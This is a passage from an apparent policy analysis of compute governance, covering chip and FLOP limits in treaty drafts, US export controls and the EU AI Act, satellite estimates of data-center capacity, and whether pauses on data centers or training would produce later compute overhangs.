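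These limits are reasonably consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent MFU in 16-bit arithmetic would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored owner could therefore complete a run that needed approval, but could not complete a prohibited one in any practical time. Speeding up the chips by 15 percent with better cooling and higher power limits would cut the five years to a little over four.

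New chips are a bigger problem. Sixteen Rubin chips at 40 percent MFU in 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days. The draft avoids this by counting H100-equivalents instead of chips, but the conversion depends on the number format:

| Format for the comparison | One Rubin chip in H100-equivalents | Rubin chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 8-bit | about 9 | 1 |
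| Rubin's 4-bit against the H100's 8-bit | about 18 | none |

A treaty with a limit this low would have to specify the format. The safest choice is the fastest format in which anyone can train well, probably 8-bit today, and the parties would have to revisit that choice if 4-bit training became common.

Faster chips don't change what their owner may do in a monitored facility, because each run is limited by its total FLOP. The extra speed would matter if a country expelled the inspectors, but the existing stock of chips would be a far greater concern than any gain from better cooling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving AI chips in existence could allow such a breakout to happen quickly. A country with a million H100-equivalents could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, in about 29 days at 40 percent MFU. Making those chips 15 percent faster would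 save it four days.

The draft allows for its thresholds going out of date by letting the parties change them, and its commentary describes them as best guesses. Scher and colleagues worry most about better algorithms, which they say have cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. To keep the same control over what people could train, the coalition would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters at the same pace. The limit would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three. The rule would then start to cover ordinary consumer computers, which is one reason the draft also restricts AI research.

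### Limits on the chips themselves

US export controls apply to a chip before anyone puts it in a building. The main measure is *total processing performance*, or TPP:

> **TPP** = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is around 15,800 (990 × 16). Its 8-bit speed gives the same TPP, because the chip is twice as fast with half as many bits. When formats give different scores, the rule uses the highest. Rubin is more than twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so its TPP is based on its 8-bit speed and is about 140,000.

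Since October 2023, the strictest category has covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers data center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their *performance density* (TPP divided by the area of advanced silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each fell below the 4,800 limit, and the buyer could connect large numbers of them.

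Better cooling doesn't change a chip's score, because the calculation uses the manufacturer's peak figure. Denser racks don't change it either, because performance density depends on silicon area rather than the number of servers in a cabinet. The controls also can't take back chips that buyers already have, so they can't limit what those buyers gain from better cooling. That gain is 5 to 15 percent, which is small compared with what a single large shipment would add.

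Chip designers have repeatedly worked around these limits. The original 2022 rule combined chip speed with the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept most of their arithmetic speed, and the government dropped the link test a year later. Nvidia then made the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, putting its TPP just under one of the new limits. The H20 is poor for training, but it is good for running finished models because it reads its memory faster than the H100.

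The government now looks at memory too. Under a January 2026 rule, officials can consider sales to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, as Nvidia's H200 does. But the bandwidth test covers DRAM, the kind of memory in the stacks beside a GPU. Groq's on-chip memory isn't DRAM, so its bandwidth would count as zero, even though it is far higher than any GPU's. The main category also refers to "digital processing units", so it might not cover a purely optical or analog processor.

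For exports, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would instead ban the sale of any computing hardware for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, in countries without comparable laws. The ban would cover a new kind of chip from the start, but the seller and the government would have to know how the buyer planned to use it.

### The EU's limit on training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act still allows training above this threshold, unlike the treaty draft, which bans it above 10²⁴ FLOP.

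A developer can't avoid the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by using better hardware, because faster chips only reach it sooner. The rule also covers the largest of the fast gains, which comes from moving chips from experiments to one enormous training run. It applies wherever the chips are and whatever they were used for before.

Faster hardware reduces the warning time. Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent MFU need 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and a site 3.6 times as fast would need eight. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. A developer that plans its run properly should know well before it starts that it will cross the threshold, but one that waited until it crossed to start the notification process could have a finished model before the notice was due.

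The bigger weakness is that total FLOP doesn't measure how capable the trained model is. At the 1.9-fold annual improvement that Patel and Han found in small models, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve after two years what had previously taken 3.6 × 10²⁵. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three, so this process suits a steady trend better than a sudden jump.

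Outsiders also can't observe FLOP, but they can see a building, its power lines and its cooling equipment, so limits on facilities remain attractive despite their faults.

### What a satellite can see

The equipment that removes a data center's heat is usually outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI uses satellite images to identify the type of equipment, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. That gives the most power the computers could use. Epoch AI checks this figure against permits, company statements and the size of the electricity supply, then divides it by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips.

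Suppose a picture shows 50 chillers that can each remove two megawatts of heat from a building. If ten of them are spares, the computers use at most 80 megawatts, enough for about 62,000 H100s. With Rubin chips, the same 80 megawatts would provide around 220,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic. An observer who counted the chillers correctly but assumed the building held H100s would underestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 3.6.

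Warm-water cooling adds a smaller error. It can use dry coolers, which can look much like chillers from above because both are long boxes with fans on top. A chiller's outdoor fans have to remove the heat from its compressor as well as the heat from the computers. If the compressor uses one watt of power for every three watts of heat it moves, the fans must remove four watts for every three from the building. A dry cooler has no compressor, so if its fans removed the same total heat, they could support a third more computers. Anyone who mistook a row of dry coolers for chillers would therefore estimate the site's computing power a quarter too low.

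The heat each fan removes also depends on its speed and on the temperature of the coolant. Hotter coolant gives up more heat to the same amount of air. You can't see fan speed or coolant temperature in an ordinary photograph. A thermal image might help, but interpreting it would still require knowing the weather and how much air is flowing.

The electricity supply gives a firmer upper limit, because a site can't use more power than it receives. An observer who knew a site's total power exactly, but assumed a PUE of 1.4 when the real figure was 1.1, would underestimate the power reaching its computers by about a fifth. New cooling can't add much more error than that to an estimate based on power. The type of chip matters far more, and sales records or an inspector can identify it better than a satellite can.

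Some changes are barely visible from outside. An operator can fit cold plates inside a hall and keep the old chillers, or raise the chips' power limits if the building has spare electricity. Trucks delivering new racks are visible for a day or two, but they look like trucks bringing replacements for worn-out equipment. Doubling a site's power, however, requires transformers, turbines or a new grid connection, which are hard to hide.

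### Does peak speed still mean anything?

An inspector who counted every chip would still have to convert the count into compute, usually by adding up the chips' peak speeds. There is a good case that this method is becoming less reliable.

Two clusters with identical chips can already have quite different capacities because MFU varies so much. Nvidia can also raise the output of a group of inference chips without changing the group's peak speed, by having some chips process users' questions while others generate the answers.

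The variety of new chips makes this worse, because an "operation" no longer means the same thing on every chip. A GPU breaks a model into matrix multiplications, which are easy to count. The Korean company FuriosaAI builds its chips around tensor contraction, a more general operation that can do more work with each piece of data it fetches. The specialized chips from Etched and Taalas raise the same problem. Comparing the peak speeds of these chips with an H100's may not show how much work each one gets done.

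Forecasts based on past GPUs could fail for the same reason. If AI makes unusual chip designs cheaper to try, one of them might improve much faster than GPUs have. The suggested alternative is to track each type of chip separately and ask what limits its design, manufacturing and use.

But a rough measure of compute can separate the sites that deserve attention from those that don't, if most sites are well above or well below the threshold. A site with a million H100-equivalents is above a limit of 100,000 whether its MFU is 20 percent or 50. Useful work also can't exceed peak speed in the same format, except by the modest amount an owner might gain from overclocking, so a limit on peak speed is nearly a limit on the most a site could do.

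For training, the case for keeping peak speed as the measure seems stronger for now. GPUs and similar chips such as TPUs do almost all large training runs, and no unconventional design has shown a large advantage in training per joule. MFU varies by a factor of about two, which is less than a year's growth in the world's compute. For inference, critics of peak speed have the better argument. The H20 can serve users well despite its low arithmetic speed, and Groq's chips are an even clearer example. A rule about running AI models should also measure memory speed, or test how quickly a chip runs a standard model.

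### Ways to repair a limit

A rule based on **counting chips** is mostly unaffected by better cooling or denser packing. Better cooling would make each of a country's million H100s perhaps 5 to 15 percent faster, but it wouldn't change their number. The error from ignoring this speedup is small compared with the uncertainty in Epoch AI's chip counts, so finding the missing chips should come well before measuring how well the known ones are cooled. A plain count fails once owners can replace old chips with faster ones, so the rule has to count in H100-equivalents and state the number format.

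A rule that covers upgrades, as the federal bill does, applies directly to hardware swaps. It works best for physical changes that an inspector can see and a supplier has to deliver, and it works badly for firmware. It also needs an exception for repairs, but a limited one, because "repairing" an H100 by replacing it with a Rubin chip would multiply its 8-bit speed by nine. A broad ban would also block some upgrades that nobody objects to, such as replacing a wasteful chiller to save water. Lawmakers could allow efficiency improvements while lowering the site's permitted computer power, so that the saved power went to the grid.

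Limits can also be revised on a schedule. If leading chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, a power limit has to fall by 29 percent a year to hold compute steady at sites that use the newest chips. A 50-megawatt limit would become 36 megawatts after one year, 26 after two and 18 after three. Sites built to the old limit would exceed the new one, and their owners would fight every reduction, so it would be easier to limit compute instead of power from the start. A schedule also can't help with a jump that happens between revisions.

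The treaty draft goes furthest, by restricting research. It covers work on AI algorithms and research that could endanger verification, which might include work on a radically more efficient chip. But a ban on hardware research seems hard to justify. It would be broad, because the same engineering goes into phones, game consoles and scientific computers, and a new chip design adds no computing capacity until a factory makes it. Very few factories can make leading chips, and inspectors could monitor them much more easily than the world's engineers. A ban on cooling research would be even harder to justify, because better cooling would improve existing chips so little.

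### How much margin a limit needs

Whatever remains has to come from setting the limit below the level that would be dangerous. Let *D* be the capacity that regulators consider dangerous, and *J* the largest factor by which an operator could increase its capacity before anyone noticed and stopped it. An operator exactly at the limit could reach the limit multiplied by *J*. To keep that no higher than *D*:

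> **Highest safe limit** = *D* ÷ *J*

Suppose regulators decide that 100,000 H100s working together at 40 percent MFU would be dangerous. That number is only for illustration, and so is the assumption that the operator starts with H100s. The right limit depends on what the operator could do before a response:

| What the operator could do in time | *J* | Highest safe limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise power limits by 20 to 40 percent with better cooling | 1.15 | 87,000 |
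| Do that and raise MFU from 40 to 50 percent | 1.44 | 70,000 |
| Replace the H100s with Rubin chips and raise MFU to 50 percent | 4.5 | 22,000 |

The 1.15 figure is the top of the range for installed chips. Multiplying the gains is cautious because it may overstate the total, since a site may not have enough electricity for both. The last row uses the 3.6-fold gain in 8-bit arithmetic at fixed power (3.6 × 1.25 = 4.5).

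The difference between the second and third rows shows the value of good monitoring. New settings take minutes and better software takes weeks or months, so regulators may have to assume that both will happen before they can act. Refilling a site takes months and needs tens of thousands of new chips. If suppliers had to report large deliveries, regulators could step in before the swap was complete, and could therefore set the limit at 70,000 instead of 22,000. Owners could then keep three times as much compute for the same level of safety, which should make the reporting requirement easier to accept.

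The limit needs a separate margin for measurement error. If a site's real capacity could be one and a half times the estimate, the measured limit has to be lower by the same factor. In the middle case, it would fall from 70,000 to about 46,000. Here too, an inspection that halves the uncertainty could be worth more to an owner than a large gain in efficiency.

The calculation also has to cover all the sites that could work together. Five linked sites with 70,000 H100s each would have 350,000 in total before any upgrades. The federal bill partly deals with this by treating "otherwise connected sites" under common ownership as one data center, although it isn't clear whether a fibre-optic cable between two cities would count as a connection. A limit on each developer's total fleet would be safer, and it would have to include rented chips.

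*D* is the hardest number to choose. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training compute would produce dangerous abilities, so they set their thresholds low. Whatever the right figure is, it falls as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year, the figure would halve in about 13 months, so a limit of 70,000 that was correct when it took effect would by then need to be about 35,000, even if chips had not become any faster.

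## Would a halt on new data centers store up a later jump?

A halt on new data centers would delay growth in compute, and some of that growth could arrive in a sudden jump afterwards. The size of the jump depends on what else the halt stops. If owners can keep putting better chips into old buildings, there would be little delayed growth to release quickly. If they can't, but factories keep making chips, existing sites could gain several years of improvement within months. If chip production stops as well, the first new chips would take most of a year or longer to come into use.

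### The case that it would

Suppose a government bans new data centers for three years but restricts nothing else. If leading chips keep getting 40 percent more efficient each year, the best ones will do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per joule by the end (1.4³). Developers without new sites will try harder to get more from the old ones. Chipmakers may stockpile chips or sell them in countries that have no ban. When the ban expires or a court strikes it down, developers will rush to catch up. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, returning to the old trend would require almost 16 times the compute that existed when the ban began.

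A ban on using compute could store up a larger jump than a halt on new data centers. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum essay, argues that a moratorium on large training runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang". Chips and buildings would keep accumulating, and the first run after the ban could use all of them. Safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study.

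### Altman's argument for moving early

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used similar reasoning to argue for sooner rather than later reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans. His post *Planning for AGI and beyond* said short timelines were more likely to bring a "slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The reasoning is the same as in Sandberg's argument about early singularities, where scarce hardware limits the number of copies. But Altman's post also said leading developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of compute for new models.

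One forum reader objected that the overhang is large if AGI comes early, because developers haven't yet bought all the compute they could afford. Another replied that Altman was probably comparing early AGI with AGI after a ten-year delay, when it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both can be right, because the first reader meant how much more a developer could spend and the second meant how cheap computing would become.

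Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject Altman's argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have threshold effects, so that a small improvement past some point has enormous consequences. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might be smart enough to invent algorithms and chips that soon let a thousand faster AIs run. They add that if training an AI takes much more compute than running it, a great deal of hardware becomes available for copies once training ends. Moving early doesn't prevent either problem.

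The argument about thresholds is stronger for algorithms than for chips, because chips have to be manufactured first. The hardware freed when training ends is also an overhang, but it would exist with or without a halt.

Altman's later actions are also hard to reconcile with the argument. In early 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about. In a later comment on the article's forum version, its author added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the argument was an excuse. Their judgment about Altman's motives doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but moving early can't keep chips scarce if the developer is also buying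 them as fast as possible.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and wants governments to prioritize international coordination.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

If pauses usually stored up progress, the history of other technologies should contain examples. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and found none.

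Heninger searched several hundred graphs from a database of 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and from 21 case studies of technological progress. To count as an overhang, a graph had to show steady progress, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and the rapid growth had to come from an input that had kept improving, as chips might during an AI pause.

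The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a car with a jet engine broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. The record then rose very quickly for two years but stalled again before quite reaching the old trend. Few people spend much money on record-breaking cars, and Heninger suspects that in a more important field someone would have used a jet engine earlier.

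Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also paused and then sped up, but nobody imposed those pauses. Cable progress paused because the next generation needed three technical changes at once instead of the usual one, and it later caught up completely. Accelerator progress stalled whenever engineers had exhausted a design and sped up when they found a new one.

Prohibition is a better test of a ban because the United States outlawed alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods kept improving. Heninger couldn't find good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that prices suddenly fell.

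Heninger offers several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift bans completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the pause a year later. Bans also drive away investors and skilled workers. Finally, a ban can slow progress on an input, such as chips, if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for it. Fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, but AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for TPUs.

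The study is good evidence that catch-up growth isn't automatic, but weaker evidence about how often a ban leads to a jump, because Heninger doesn't say how many of the technologies had ever faced an outside pause. If only a handful had, one partial match would be a fairly high rate.

AI may also differ from most other technologies. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In the forum discussion of the study, another reader expected nuclear power to show some catch-up growth if governments relaxed safety rules, but only after the industry had slowly rebuilt its workforce and factories.

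Heninger's point about demand depends on the kind of halt. A ban on AI development would remove much of the market for AI chips, whereas a ban on new data centers would leave AI companies with customers, revenue and a strong reason to buy more efficient chips for their existing sites. Heninger considers an overhang plausible but thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a ban.

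### What freezing compute would do to the schedule

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of how compute, researchers and automation combine to produce AI progress, called the AI Futures Model. During the 2026 debate over the Sanders bill, one of the group's forecasters used it to estimate what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing. The estimate uses two milestones, first an *automated coder*, which is an AI that can do all the work of software engineering, and then superintelligence.

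| When compute stops growing | Automated coder | From automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Freezing compute in 2027 would delay the automated coder by nine years, while freezing it in 2029 would delay it by only about one. The later freeze has less effect because developers keep the compute they already have. If compute grows two- to threefold a year, they would have four to nine times as much in 2029 as in 2027. Their software would also be closer to an automated coder.

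The long delay in the 2027 case comes from two effects. In the model, a tenfold increase in experiment compute makes research 2.5 times as productive. Experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year, which raises research output by 30 to 55 percent a year. Growth in the human workforce adds only 10 to 20 percent a year. About 70 percent of the growth in research output therefore comes from compute, and a freeze would leave only the remaining 30 percent of that growth.

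Software progress slows gradually under a halt, because researchers keep the compute they already have. It falls toward 30 percent of its normal pace, averaging about 50 percent over the first 12 years. Training runs also stop getting larger. If larger runs would have supplied half of all progress and software the other half, total progress averages about a quarter of its normal pace, so those 12 years bring about three years' worth of progress.

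This simplified calculation leaves out automation. The full model includes it but caps the increase in research output from extra coding labor alone at 15-fold, because AI coders still need compute to test their ideas.

The model doesn't include AI that automates hardware research. Without a freeze, such AI might design better chips and shorten the time to superintelligence. A complete freeze would prevent developers from using those chips, so it would probably slow the last stage more than the model estimates. But if the ban covered only new buildings, AI could still help owners get more compute from existing sites.

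*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simpler model that makes compute even more important. It measures progress by the *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In the model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the second halves the first. A complete freeze would eventually bring the growth of time horizons close to zero.

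OpenAI's spending plans implied slower compute growth from about 2028. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that slowdown means AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The model assumes that compute, not labor, limits research, which rules out AI rapidly improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Pachocki lends some support to this assumption, writing that important algorithmic advances tend to go with access to compute. If the assumption is wrong, a freeze would delay such AI much less.

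Both forecasts also predate the November figures showing faster pretraining progress at OpenAI. If useful abilities improve at that pace too, an automated coder could arrive well before 2030. A freeze in 2027 would then be closer to the model's 2029 case.

### How much a doubling would undo

A twofold intensity gain would weaken the freeze. If it arrived at the start of 2027, just as everything else stopped growing, research output would rise 1.32-fold under the model's rule (2.5 to the power of log₁₀ 2).

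Training runs could also be twice as large. If compute normally triples every year, it doubles in 7.6 months, which equals nearly four months of normal progress if compute accounts for half of all progress. Late in a long freeze, with progress at 15 to 25 percent of its normal pace, the larger runs would therefore save between one and two years. If the 1.32-fold boost to research lasted throughout, the total saving would be about four years, but the boost would probably fade as researchers used up the easier ideas. By this rough calculation, the automated coder would arrive between 2035 and 2038 instead of 2039.

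With a freeze in 2029, a doubling could save about a year at most, since the freeze costs only a year to begin with.

Better cooling can't double available compute. Installed chips with higher power limits would gain at most 15 percent, and by the same reasoning, a gain of that size would bring the 2039 date forward by three months to a year. New chips could double compute in 8-bit arithmetic, so a freeze in compute has to cover chip replacements as well as construction.

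### How quickly a developer could catch up

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what happens if a developer pauses its research while its compute keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, going from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed. Compute quadruples every year, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a given model does research twice as fast after a year's wait. For a pause at the very start, Gan's equations reduce to:

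> **Arrival date with a pause** = log₂(2ᵗ + 2ᵖ − 1)

Here *t* is the arrival date without a pause and *p* is the length of the pause, both in years. With *t* = 1.5 and *p* = 1, the final system arrives after 1.94 years, or about 23 months. The 12-month pause therefore delays it by only five months. The system arrives 11 months after the pause ends instead of 18, which is a small example of a compute overhang.

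If compute had also stopped growing during the pause, the developer would have resumed where it stopped. The climb would still have taken the full 18 months, and the delay would have been the full 12 months.

A faster climb isn't necessarily more dangerous overall. At full speed, Gan's scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Even if safety research made no progress, a one-year pause at the start would lower the risk by almost five percentage points, because the developer would later spend less time operating dangerous models. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk, because the developer would spend that year operating an already dangerous model.

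The result for early pauses depends on the assumption that each advance is equally dangerous however quickly it comes. If rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, an early pause could increase the risk too. Gan notes that both Bostrom and the AI Futures Project have warned about this kind of overhang. The AI Futures Project still recommends a long delay. In its recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

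### What different halts leave free to grow

The table compares three-year halts, on the assumption that chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, existing sites get no extra electricity, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year where nothing stops it. Algorithms could improve in every case.

| What stops | What can still grow | Compute after three years | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
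| Large training runs | Chips, buildings and designs | Up to 16 times the start | A far larger run within days or weeks |
| New buildings | Chips in existing sites, and designs | Up to 2.7 times | Growth as fast as construction allows |
| New buildings and upgrades | Chip stockpiles and designs | About the same | A rise of up to 2.7-fold, within months if the chips are in stock |
| Buildings, upgrades and chip production | Designs | About the same or slightly less | First new chips running after 7 to 13 months |

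Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls a data center moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute. Under a moratorium, owners could still raise the compute in existing sites 2.7-fold, which equals 13 months of ordinary growth. The moratorium would still hold back about two years of growth, and little of that could arrive immediately when it ended. Even if chipmakers had stockpiled chips, developers would first need data centers to run them in.

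Banning upgrades as well would keep compute lower during the halt but make a jump afterwards more likely. The sites would still have power and cooling, and their owners could replace three-year-old chips all at once. The speed of replacement would depend on how many chips had been stockpiled, since making enough to refill all the large sites could take a year and a half. Chipmakers have little reason to make chips that nobody is allowed to install, but a fixed expiry date for the ban would give them a reason to start production several months before it ended.

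Stopping chip production would prevent a stockpile from building up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas, export controls and a global register of chips among its proposed ways to pause AI. Chip designs could improve a great deal before the quotas ended, but making and installing the first new chips would take at least seven months, which would give governments some warning.

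Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose hardware that limits how much computation chips can do or shuts down clusters above a certain size. Such limits could stop large training runs without closing data centers. But they would leave the chips in place, so anyone who defeated the limits would regain full capacity at once.

A national halt would also leave chipmakers free to sell to other countries unless export rules stopped them. Scher and colleagues propose phasing in an international agreement that could last for decades. A government could also end a halt in stages. If it let owners replace a quarter of their chips every three months, the 2.7-fold rise would take a year, which is close to the recent pace of growth. If the halt collapsed instead, the speed of the rise would depend on how many finished chips owners and chipmakers already had.
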